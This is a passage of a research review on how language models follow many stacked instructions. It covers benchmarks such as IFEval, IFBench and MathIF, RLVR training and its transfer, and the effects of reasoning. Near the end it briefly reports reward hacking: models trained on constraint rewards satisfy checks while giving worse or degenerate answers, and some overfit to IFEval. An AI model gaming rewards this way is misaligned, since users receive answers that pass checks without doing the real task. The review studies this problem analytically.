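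An experiment described by Kutomanov gives more direct evidence that training can raise a model's score without changing its size. Researchers gave Llama 4 Maverick further reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when it met every criterion on a checklist, and its score on complex instructions rose by 6.7 points. An LLM judge scored that test instead of a program, so the gain is not directly comparable with the figures above.

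*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) compared five open-weight models on prompts with up to ten instructions. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from 2023, followed the fewest instructions, although it has several times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. Post-training may explain only part of the gap between these two models, because they came from different developers and also differ in design and pretraining.

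Vasileva's rankings need some care because the scores also depended on whether the models marked their answers correctly. The models had to put the final text between two tags, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did only 47 per cent of the time. When the tags were missing, the program scored the whole output, including any reasoning the model had written out. Leaving out the tags is a failure to follow instructions, but a forbidden letter in the reasoning doesn't mean the essay contains one. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also often left out the tags, which may partly explain their low scores.

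Vasileva also gave partial credit for near misses, so that 48 words instead of 50 earned 0.96. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B scored 74.6 out of 100, but it fully satisfied only 46.4 per cent of constraints. Vasileva interprets such gaps as a sign that models understand a constraint but fail to keep to it throughout the response. That interpretation fits cases where a model miscounts. The inference is weaker for other constraints, such as a limit of eight letters per word, because most words in almost any English essay meet that limit and a model that ignored it could still earn partial credit.

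### From dozens of instructions to hundreds

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues' 2025 study, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used the largest numbers of instructions. As Kutomanov describes it, they asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, so every instruction was of the same kind. When given 500 words, even the best model included only 68 per cent of them, or 340.

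Accuracy fell in three ways as the number of required words rose. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before they answer, included nearly every word up to a certain number, then became much worse and less predictable. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined roughly exponentially, losing most of their accuracy early and then levelling off. A ranking based on 50 words could therefore look quite different from one based on 300. At high numbers, most errors were words the model left out.

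When the list had 150 to 200 words, models also missed noticeably more words near the end than near the beginning. This difference disappeared with the longest lists, where models missed words throughout. But Elder and colleagues found no consistent effect of position with up to ten instructions. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude and Gemini models were better at following constraints that came later in the prompt. Nearly all the models in that study did distinctly worse once a prompt had more than 15 constraints.

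Eliav counted only essays that satisfied every rule, so an essay that broke one rule out of eighty was a failure. Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who measured the share of instructions followed, would have given it almost full marks. Claude Sonnet 5, the best of Eliav's five models with ten rules, satisfied all ten in 93.8 per cent of its essays. With twenty rules, it did so in 75 per cent, and with forty in 23.8 per cent. With eighty, none of its 160 essays was perfect, and the other four models produced four perfect essays between them.

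Compounding again explains only part of the decline in Sonnet 5's results. If the model had stayed as reliable on each rule as it was with ten rules, it would have satisfied all forty about 77 per cent of the time and all eighty about 60 per cent. The added rules were also easier than the original ones. Every prompt contained the same five demanding rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence, and the added rules only required or forbade particular words.

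Eliav also varied how the rules were presented. Writing them as a bulleted list, plain lines, prose or a table made little difference for four of the models, and no format let any model cope with eighty rules. But when Gemini 3.5 Flash was given forty rules, the share it followed was 18 percentage points lower with prose than with plain lines. Some of its responses to the prose version contained no essay, only what looked like a fragment of its checking of the rules. Moving the rules from the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others.

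### Whether instructions get in one another's way

Compounding explains why models rarely follow every instruction in a long list, but not why they become less reliable on each one. Elder and colleagues argue that this is partly because the instructions conflict. They excluded outright contradictions, such as requiring and forbidding the same word, and focused on what they call soft conflicts, where two instructions are hard but not impossible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any.

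Elder and colleagues' benchmark, ScaledIF, has 538 IFEval tasks, each with between two and ten instructions. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88 per cent of the instructions when there were two and 66 per cent when there were ten. To measure conflict, they split each set of instructions into pairs, had the model respond to each pair separately, and counted how often it failed to follow at least one of the two. They divided the total number of these failures by the number of instructions to get the set's conflict score.

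The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten, which the researchers take as a sign that conflict explains part of the decline. But the score would have risen at least as much even if the average pair were no harder. Each of ten instructions belongs to nine pairs, while each of two belongs to only one, so the number of pairs alone would raise the score ninefold, to 2.16. Longer lists do contain more pairs that could clash, but the rising score does not show how much those clashes contribute to the decline.

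Comparisons between prompts with the same number of instructions are better evidence. Among prompts with two instructions, those with higher conflict scores had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.79. Among prompts with ten, the correlation was only −0.37, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. These figures may overstate the role of conflict, because a pair also counts as conflicting if one instruction is hard on its own. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that models may also struggle with the number of instructions itself, and that some conflicts appear only among three or more. For example, limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence are easy to satisfy two at a time but harder all together.

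In Harada and colleagues' programming test, when the only style rule was to keep every line of code within 79 characters, Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 99 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97 per cent. When the prompt also contained five other style rules, their success rates fell to 20 and 2 per cent. Two of those rules required a licence notice and a description of each function, which add lines of prose that can easily exceed the limit. Conflict between the rules is therefore a plausible explanation, but the rules were compatible, and GPT-4o followed all six in 68 per cent of its programs. The models' ability to write working code hardly changed as rules were added.

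Two studies from August 2026 seem to disagree about whether interference between instructions causes the decline. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tested three commercial models, concludes that it does. Vasileva finds that failures are nearly independent and that interference between pairs is not the cause. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation between breaking one and breaking the other was only 0.07, and some of that arose because several constraints depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

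However, these findings are compatible. Suppose adding a word limit makes a model worse at avoiding the letter "e". The limit has then interfered, even if responses that break it are no more likely than others to contain an "e". Vasileva's correlations show that failures do not cluster within a response, but constraints can still lower one another's success rates. In her data, those rates fall by about 8 per cent of their previous value with each constraint added. She also rejected up to 98 per cent of randomly drawn combinations because they were incompatible, so the test contains fewer conflicts than a carelessly written prompt might.

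Even when constraints are nearly independent, the formula does not work on an average over many models. With eight constraints, the 15 models Vasileva tested satisfied each one 40.7 per cent of the time on average. Raising that to the eighth power predicts complete success on less than 0.1 per cent of prompts, but the measured figure was 5.7 per cent. The average combines very different success rates across models and constraints. If one model always succeeded and another always failed, their average success rate would be 50 per cent for a single constraint and also 50 per cent for all eight.

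Kutomanov tried to remove conflict between instructions. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a text made of random nouns and a list of rules such as replacing "lake" with "stone" wherever it occurred. Each rule applied to a different word, so following one could not make another harder, and the text had no meaning for the model to preserve. Across almost 3,000 requests, accuracy still fell as the number of rules rose, so at least for this model, adding instructions makes them harder to follow even when they cannot conflict. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95 per cent of replacements correctly, but only about half as many if every word in the text had to change.

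Giving models more attempts helps only a little. In Elder and colleagues' ten-instruction test, Llama 3.3 70B followed 66 per cent of the instructions. This rose to 70 per cent when the model rewrote its response five times and an LLM judge chose the best version, and would have reached 75 per cent with a perfect judge. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* had a model reorganise the list of instructions first, merging duplicates and stating which rule takes priority in a conflict. This helped weak models a lot, but made no difference to strong ones or even hurt them. In Vasileva's test, planning before writing had no effect, while correcting a draft or choosing the best of five attempts let models handle one or two more constraints. She concludes that the only real remedy is to make models more reliable on each constraint, which developers can train for directly with RLVR.

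## Do gains carry over to constraints the model was not trained on?

RLVR could teach a model to follow instructions carefully in general, or only to follow the kinds of instruction it was trained on. So far, the gains carry over fairly well to new constraints that resemble those used in training, but hardly at all to instructions of a different kind.

### How a model can practise for IFEval

A developer can train a model for IFEval without using its prompts, by adding the same constraint types to thousands of other tasks. IFEval's public checking programs can then select good responses for instruction tuning or supply the reward in RLVR. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites the developers of Nemotron-4 340B, who reported combining synthetic instructions with IFEval's constraint types. Developers may also train on these constraints unintentionally,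 because they often use text written by other models, which may contain many of the same constraints.

Learning to avoid commas this way is useful, but it makes a model's IFEval score a poor guide to how the model handles other instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues note that some models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80 per cent on IFEval.

### Scores on 58 new constraint types

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test models on unfamiliar constraints. It has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts, most of which add a constraint to a real user's request to a chatbot. The constraints include keeping a ratio of two statements to every question, ending each sentence with an emoji, and using only words with a prime number of letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in 2025, scored below 50 per cent.

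*STAIF* (July 2026) reports that, under strict scoring, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 followed every instruction in 86 to 90 per cent of IFEval's prompts but only 39 to 40 per cent of IFBench's.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval, meaning they have learned its particular constraints rather than the general skill. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. A model trained on neither set would probably still do better at avoiding commas than at using only words of prime length.

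A larger model does somewhat better on these constraints. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) placed 54 of the 58 types in conversations of four to ten user turns, with one to three constraints per conversation. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5 satisfied every constraint in 14.8 per cent of conversations at 4 billion parameters and 22.2 per cent at 27 billion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 models tested, reached 48.4 per cent with reasoning on. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in up to eight attempts, so every task was possible.

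### What training improved

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraint types for training, called IFTrain, and used them with IFEval's types in RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's scores rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. That put it ahead of most leading models of the time on IFBench, though not OpenAI's o3. *STAIF* reports a similar result for another 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 52.7 across IFBench's four scores, compared with 46.4 for Gemini 2.5. On this kind of test, targeted training can matter more than a large difference in size.

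Several choices affected how far the gains carried over:

- **Variety of constraints.** A larger and more varied set of training constraints helped on IFBench. Adding more of IFEval's own types mainly raised the IFEval score.
- **Several constraints at once.** Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on fewer, although IFBench's prompts have at most two.
- **Range of values.** Models did worse on IFEval when the numbers in training never overlapped with those in the test, for example when they practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then faced limits of 1 to 20. A range that included the test values and went beyond them worked about as well as the exact test range, and often better.
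- **Training method.** The researchers compared RLVR with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. With the same starting model and prompts, RLVR reached 89.7 on IFEval and DPO 79.7. On IFBench, the difference was only 30.6 to 29.3.

Some of the new constraints, however, closely resemble those used in training. One IFTrain constraint requires a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, and IFBench contains practically the same one. Another requires a palindrome, while IFBench requires ten. A third requires one keyword once and another twice, and IFBench extends this pattern to four keywords. The researchers designed IFTrain to teach skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying, so some resemblance is unsurprising. Still, because of this resemblance, the rise from 25.5 to 44.6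 partly measures transfer to constraints similar to those in training.

The training also made some responses worse. One prompt combined a problem about the price of flowers with requirements for at least 972 words, certain keywords and highlighted text. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem. An LLM judge given the prompts without their constraints also rated the model's responses lower after training than before.

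Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a reward model that scored the response as a whole. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a judged test of general chat quality, rose from 21.3 to 31.6, close to the 33.5 it had before RLVR. But it scored only 30 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 without the extra reward. The two runs also differed in other settings, but the results suggest that much of the improvement on new constraints came from giving the constraint priority over the task.

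### Whether more training data helps

In *DecIF*, Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data instead. They had Llama 3.1 70B write both instructions, with constraints drawn from a fixed pool, and responses, then used 10,000 to 90,000 of these examples for instruction tuning. Scores on IFEval, Multi-IF and LiveBench rose at first and then levelled off or fell. The score on FollowBench, which GPT-4o judged, kept rising. The best balance came at 30,000 examples.

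Hui and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the precise constraints, while performance on the more subjective ones in FollowBench benefited from a wider range of situations. They did not test this, and an LLM judge might also have favoured the style of the training responses. They also found that when Qwen3 32B rather than Llama wrote the 30,000 examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on FollowBench's stricter measure rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while its IFEval score fell by about two points.

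A 2026 study, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, seems to point the other way. Han and Huang trained two models on each of two general instruction datasets, using either all the data or a tenth of it chosen for quality by one of five methods. Models trained on the chosen tenth usually did better on tests of knowledge and in an LLM judge's comparisons. On IFEval, models trained on all the data scored higher in all four settings, for instance by 48.8 to 42.4 for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset. Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on how much the training data covers than on its quality. Their IFEval comparison did not include a random tenth, so the lower scores may be due to the selection methods discarding useful examples, though it would be odd for all five to do so.

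The two findings are compatible. General instruction data contains relatively few exact constraints, so cutting it by 90 per cent may remove most of the model's practice at following them. Data built around a fixed pool of constraints repeats them often, so further examples add little.

### Constraints on part of an answer

Constraints in IFEval and IFBench usually apply to the whole response, but people often have requirements for only one part of it. In *LIFT* (October 2026), Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues gave models an outline for a document and attached constraints to individual sections. In a document about ice hockey championships, for example, the history section had to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Other constraints specified what a section had to discuss, and an LLM judge checked those.

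Strong models did well on documents with an outline, where GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1. It averaged only 0.71 when there was no outline and every constraint applied to the whole response, even though those prompts had far fewer constraints. Goldstein and colleagues found that the number of constraints did not explain the drop. A rule for the whole response may be easier to break by accident, since a single opening line in normal case breaks a rule that the whole response be in capitals.

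GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.59 on outlined documents and 0.71 on those without an outline. Each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere in the document also lowered its score on a section by 5.5 per cent, even though the section itself had the same number of constraints. The loss was smaller for Qwen3 32B, at 4.7 per cent, and for Qwen3.8, at 1.1 per cent. Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters but also belongs to a later generation.

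Goldstein and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on either IFTrain or their own data, LIFT-Train. Training on LIFT-Train also rewards the model for covering the requested content. People wrote the instructions and criteria in AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, the last two tests in the table. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
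|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each kind of training produced a large gain on the test most like it and little elsewhere. Training that raised scores on section-by-section constraints by 40 points raised IFBench scores by less than one point. This is the clearest evidence that such training does not teach a model to follow instructions in general, at least at 7 billion parameters. The small changes on the last two tests could be due to chance.

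IFTrain also shortened the model's answers. On prompts kept out of training, the median length fell from 114 words to 28.5 and then to 18, and some responses in training consisted of little more than the required words. LIFT-Train did not shorten answers. But the gain on LIFT's own test may be inflated, because the same lenient judge supplied both the training reward and the test score. The judge accepted 45 of the 78 responses that human annotators rejected.

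### Rewording a familiar prompt

A model that relies on familiar phrasing should do worse when the same request is reworded. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a set of ten. Some versions only changed the wording, some added a harmless extra instruction, and some altered a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. A model got credit for a set only if it succeeded on all ten prompts.

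GPT-5's score fell from 95.9 per cent on the original prompts to 78.4 per cent on the sets of ten. Qwen3 0.6B, with 600 million parameters, fell from 58.0 to 22.2. Part of the drop arises because a model must get all ten prompts in a set right. A model that succeeded independently on 95.9 per cent of prompts would do so only about 66 per cent of the time, so GPT-5 was more consistent than independent successes would predict. Models also sometimes pass a prompt on one attempt and fail it on another.

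The results for rewording alone are more relevant to this question. GPT-5, the strongest model, succeeded on the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4 per cent of cases, and Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest, did so in 41.4 per cent. Rewording lowered Qwen3 0.6B's score by about 17 points and GPT-5's by at most 5.5, which is too little to suggest that GPT-5 had merely memorised IFEval's phrasing.

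### Failing to understand or failing to execute

A model that breaks a new constraint may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it but been unable to follow it. Many of IFBench's constraints are easy to explain but hard to follow. For example, most people would immediately understand an instruction to alternate words with odd and even numbers of syllables, but would need several drafts to do it. Counting letters is even harder for a model that processes text as tokens.

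An experiment by Dong and colleagues gives good evidence that models sometimes understand an instruction but fail to carry it out. They took 48 prompts with a word limit and tested Qwen3 8B on each one with every limit from 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures, although any response within the first limit is also within the second, and the model can hardly have understood one limit and not the other. They also found that Qwen3 4B became more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B when it generated several responses and rejected the bad ones. If it had misread the instructions, more attempts should have helped much less.

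Pyatkin and colleagues found less consistent results. After RLVR, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 45.9 on IFBench when given the task and constraint together, and 71.7 when it only had to rewrite an existing response to fit the constraint. This suggests it understood many constraints it could not satisfy while also doing the task. But a model trained from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored lower when rewriting (50.0) than when given the task and constraint together (55.8).

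The experiment with number ranges is harder to interpret. A model that understood "at most" should be able to apply it to any number, so its trouble with limits it wasn't trained on could mean it understands the instruction only shallowly. The trouble could also arise because writing three sentences takes different skills from writing thirty.

Models may also understand a constraint but give it low priority. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, following the constraint strictly conflicts with writing a usable recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many models favour the recipe, while models trained with RLVR tend to favour the constraint.

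Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model to write a program that checks a constraint, then running the program on responses whose correct verdicts they already know. The computer does the counting, so a wrong program would suggest that the model misunderstood the constraint, provided it can code well enough. Asking the model to mark the responses itself would be less informative, because marking also requires counting. If the program is right but the model's own responses fail it, the researchers could show the model the results and let it revise. If the revised responses passed, that would suggest the model had been unable to keep count. The researchers could also tell the model that the constraint matters more than the quality of the answer. If its compliance improved immediately, that would suggest it had been putting quality first. The constraints would have to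 be new, because the checkers for IFEval and IFBench are public and a model could reproduce one from memory.

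## Does reasoning before answering improve instruction following?

A model that understands a constraint but loses count while writing might do better if it could plan its answer first. Reasoning models can do this because they write a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before the answer. Two studies from May 2025 found that reasoning often made models worse at following explicit constraints. Later work shows that reasoning helps with some constraints and hurts with others, and that training can improve compliance and accuracy together.

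Developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics and code using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They also train smaller models to imitate larger models' chains of thought. In both cases, a correct solution counts the same with or without commas, so the training does not encourage models to obey an instruction to avoid commas.

### Constraints added to mathematics problems

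*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test that adds constraints to 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Each problem has one to three constraints from a list of 15, which includes a maximum length, a required language, a ban on capital letters and a fixed closing phrase. A program can check whether a response meets each constraint.

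The researchers tested 23 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows figures for two families, in per cent. The R1-Distill models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1.

| Model | Followed every constraint | Solved the problem, no constraints | Solved the problem, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.9 | 41.0 | 32.1 |
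| Qwen3 1.7B | 30.2 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.9 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 17.1 | 52.9 | 31.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 26.4 | 65.2 | 48.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 39.3 | 67.1 | 51.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 42.6 | 71.4 | 57.6 |

Qwen3 14B had the highest compliance of all 23 models, following every constraint in just over half of the prompts. Compliance rose steadily with size among the R1-Distill models and less regularly in Qwen3, though with 420 prompts a gap of six or seven points is close to what chance can produce. Size predicted compliance poorly across families. The 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama followed every constraint in 41.4 per cent of prompts, slightly less often than Qwen3 4B.

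Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and instruction following trade off against each other, but their comparison between models doesn't show this. The eight models that solved the most problems without constraints were also the eight that followed constraints most often. Adding constraints did lower accuracy for 21 of the 23 models. This shows that constraints can interfere with solving math problems, but not that reasoning makes models worse at following constraints.

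Their training experiment is more relevant. They trained four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using imitation of another model's reasoning, reinforcement learning, or both. After both kinds of training, the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 13.6 to 32.8, while its compliance on MathIF fell from 16.0 to 7.6 per cent. The other three models' compliance fell by about two points at most, but it started at 10 per cent or lower and so had little room to fall. The experiment therefore shows one clear case of reasoning training reducing compliance, in a model that followed few constraints to begin with.

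### The same models with and without reasoning

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with and without reasoning on IFEval, with loose scoring, and on ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions combine constraints that can depend on one another. Most of the models were not reasoning models, so the researchers prompted them to think step by step about the constraints before answering. The table gives the percentage of constraints satisfied by six of the 13 models tested this way.

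| Model | IFEval, no reasoning | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, no reasoning | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

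Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 12 of the 13 models and the ComplexBench scores of all 13. The drop was not reliably smaller for larger models, since the Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters each lost just over eight points on IFEval.

The losses were much smaller in models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2 on IFEval with its built-in thinking mode and 90.6 without it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3, against 85.2 for DeepSeek-V3, though R1's extra training may also have affected its score. The large drops therefore came mainly from prompting ordinary models to reason, so they are weak evidence about models trained to reason.

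Li and colleagues also went through all 541 IFEval prompts and over 1,000 from ComplexBench by hand to find where reasoning had helped or hurt. In one case where it helped, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a cover letter with exactly "Call me at" and a telephone number. The model added a full stop when it answered at once, but left it out after reasoning. In another case, where reasoning hurt, the model had to repeat a request word for word without using any commas. After reasoning, it repeated one sentence too many, and that sentence contained a comma. Reasoning also led models to add helpful extras that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

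One published example of reasoning hurting instruction following is doubtful. Claude wrote an Italian haiku that met every constraint, but the researchers counted it as breaking the ban on commas because the reasoning before it contained commas. Most users would presumably want the ban to apply only to the poem. If the researchers scored many responses this way, they exaggerated the harm from reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) avoids this confusion by testing instructions that explicitly apply to the reasoning, such as a limit on its length.

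To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured attention. When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that governs how much that token contributes to the result, and the weights add up to one. For each token $t$ of the answer, the researchers averaged the weights on the words that state the constraints:

$$\bar{\alpha}_t = \frac{1}{L\,|C|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

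$C$ is the set of constraint tokens in the prompt, $L$ is the number of layers (the model's successive stages of computation), and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is the weight that layer $l$ gives to token $j$. The average over the answer was lower after reasoning in most cases. In the small models plotted, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, it generally fell further when reasoning had turned a success into a failure.

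Some fall in attention to the constraints is almost inevitable, however, because the attention weights add up to one and a page of reasoning takes weight away from the text before it. The reasoning may also restate the constraints, and this measure would count attention to the restatement as inattention to the constraints. The larger fall in the lost cases is more informative, but it doesn't prove that lower attention caused the failures.

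The researchers tried four remedies. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some models but cut Llama 3.1 70B's IFEval score from 77.3 to 44.5. Having the model review and revise its answer raised Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score from 57.7 to 74.3, above the 63.6 it scored without reasoning. But this made the weakest models worse and lowered most scores on ComplexBench. When models chose whether to reason, they reasoned too often. The most consistent remedy was a separate classifier, trained for each model, that predicted whether reasoning would help. Even so, 10 of the 13 models scored lower on IFEval with the classifier than with no reasoning.

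### Whether longer reasoning does more harm

The two studies differ on whether the length of the reasoning matters. Fu and colleagues divided the responses of three models into six groups by length of reasoning and found that compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. Li and colleagues correlated the length of the reasoning with the change in score that reasoning produced. They found correlations near zero for most models and concluded that length had no meaningful effect.

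Problem difficulty could explain much of this. Models tend to reason for longer on hard problems, and Fu and colleagues found that compliance was highest on the easiest problem set. Longer reasoning would then go with lower compliance even if length itself did no harm, and they describe no control for difficulty. Li and colleagues compared each response with the same model's answer to the same prompt without reasoning, which removes much of the effect of prompt difficulty.

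The studies also differed in the kind and length of reasoning. On MathIF, models worked through mathematics, and a response could run to 16,384 tokens. In the other study, they mostly thought about the constraints, and the published examples are only a few paragraphs long. If very long reasoning is rare in the data, we can't learn much about its effect from a correlation. Both studies tested the R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and these had the most negative correlations with reasoning length on IFEval, at −0.18 and −0.16. Correlations that weak mean that length accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation, but their direction agrees with the MathIF results.

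Fu and colleagues also changed the length of the reasoning directly, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results. Whenever R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints it followed. They also gave the same model further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed every constraint 19.1 per cent of the time and averaged 28.7 per cent on mathematics tests. With about 8,000 tokens, the figures were 14.3 and 39.8 per cent. This is the best evidence that length itself can reduce compliance, but it comes from one small model, and artificially prolonged reasoning may differ from naturally long reasoning.

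They think this happens because a long chain of thought separates the constraint from the answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3 32B's compliance rose from 43.8 to 59.3 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 63.8 per cent. The result fits their explanation, although repeating the constraint might help even when the original is close to the answer.

### Which constraints reasoning helps with

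In June 2026, Senthil Kumar's *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* made a cleaner comparison by running IFEval on models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their parameters or the wording of the task. IFEval's checking program looked only at the final answer, so a model told not to use commas could still use them in its reasoning without being marked down.

Reasoning slightly lowered the share of prompts on which Qwen3 followed every instruction. The loss shrank from 3.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.6 at 14 billion, then grew to 2.2 at 32 billion. In Tencent's Hunyuan family, three models gained between 1.5 and 3.3 points and the fourth model's score did not change.

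These totals are small because gains and losses partly offset each other. Between 10 and 20 per cent of Qwen3's prompts switched from success to failure or the reverse. Reasoning helped with constraints that require planning or counting across the whole response, such as a number of words or the frequency of a letter. It hurt with constraints that a single slip can break, such as a ban on commas, text entirely in lower case or an exact ending. The cover letter that Claude ended correctly after reasoning was an exception to the pattern in these models. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints this way after seeing Qwen3's results, which could have made the pattern look neater than it is, but reasoning helped and hurt the same groups in all four Hunyuan models.

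Longer final answers explain much of the harm from reasoning, because they offer more chances to break a constraint. Across all of Qwen3's responses, reasoning lowered success on the exact constraints by 8.5 points, but the loss was only about 2 points when the answers with and without reasoning were similar in length. The length of the reasoning correlated only weakly with success, negatively for planning constraints and positively for exact ones. This is closer to Li and colleagues' findings than to MathIF's.

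A model seems able to write about a rule in its reasoning and then break it, so the failures do not look like simple misunderstandings. Senthil Kumar used another model to score how relevant each chain of thought was to the constraint. For planning constraints, relevance had almost no correlation with success, and it was highest in the 39 cases where the model followed the constraint without reasoning but broke it with reasoning. The scoring model was built for web search, so its scores are a rough measure.

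*SyntaxBench* (2026) reports a similarly uneven effect in models newer than Qwen3 and Hunyuan, which date from 2025, though it tests character manipulation rather than instruction following as such. Given one example, Qwen3.6 27B did better without reasoning, while Gemma 4 31B performed almost identically with or without it on four tasks where its scores were already nearly perfect.

### Rewarding constraints as well as correct answers

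If reasoning training makes models worse at following instructions because it rewards only correct answers, then also rewarding them for following instructions should help. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on constraints raised R1-Distill-Qwen 7B's scores by up to 10 points.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, November 2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers trained Qwen3 0.6B on mathematics problems with constraints, rewarding it for both correct answers and following the constraints. Their method ranks one response above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. With reasoning on, training raised the share of MathIF responses that followed every constraint from 25.2 to 78.1 per cent, and the share with a correct answer from 25.0 to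 40.2 per cent. A simpler reward, the fraction of checks passed, achieved 70.5 and 38.8 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on the new method.

This is good evidence that accuracy and instruction following need not trade off, at least in a very small model. But the training used MathIF's own types of constraint, so the result does not show that the model would follow unfamiliar ones. The researchers also changed the scoring rules, so their figures are not comparable with those from 2025. Even after training, the model followed all the constraints slightly more often with reasoning off (81.4 per cent), though it solved far fewer problems.

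Rewarding models for meeting constraints can also make their answers worse, as Pyatkin and colleagues found. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measured this in five set-ups, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, some with reasoning on and some with it off. On average, the training raised compliance on IFBench from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100 but lowered response quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Adjusting the reward to protect quality kept it at 4.6, but compliance rose only to 34.6.

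All these training results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they do not establish whether the leading reasoning models of 2026 have closed the gap. Two earlier reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well in the business-report test by Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues. But the researchers did not test the same models with reasoning switched off, so we can't tell whether they did well because of reasoning or other differences in their training.

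## Why did larger models do worse on some simple instructions, and has that lasted?

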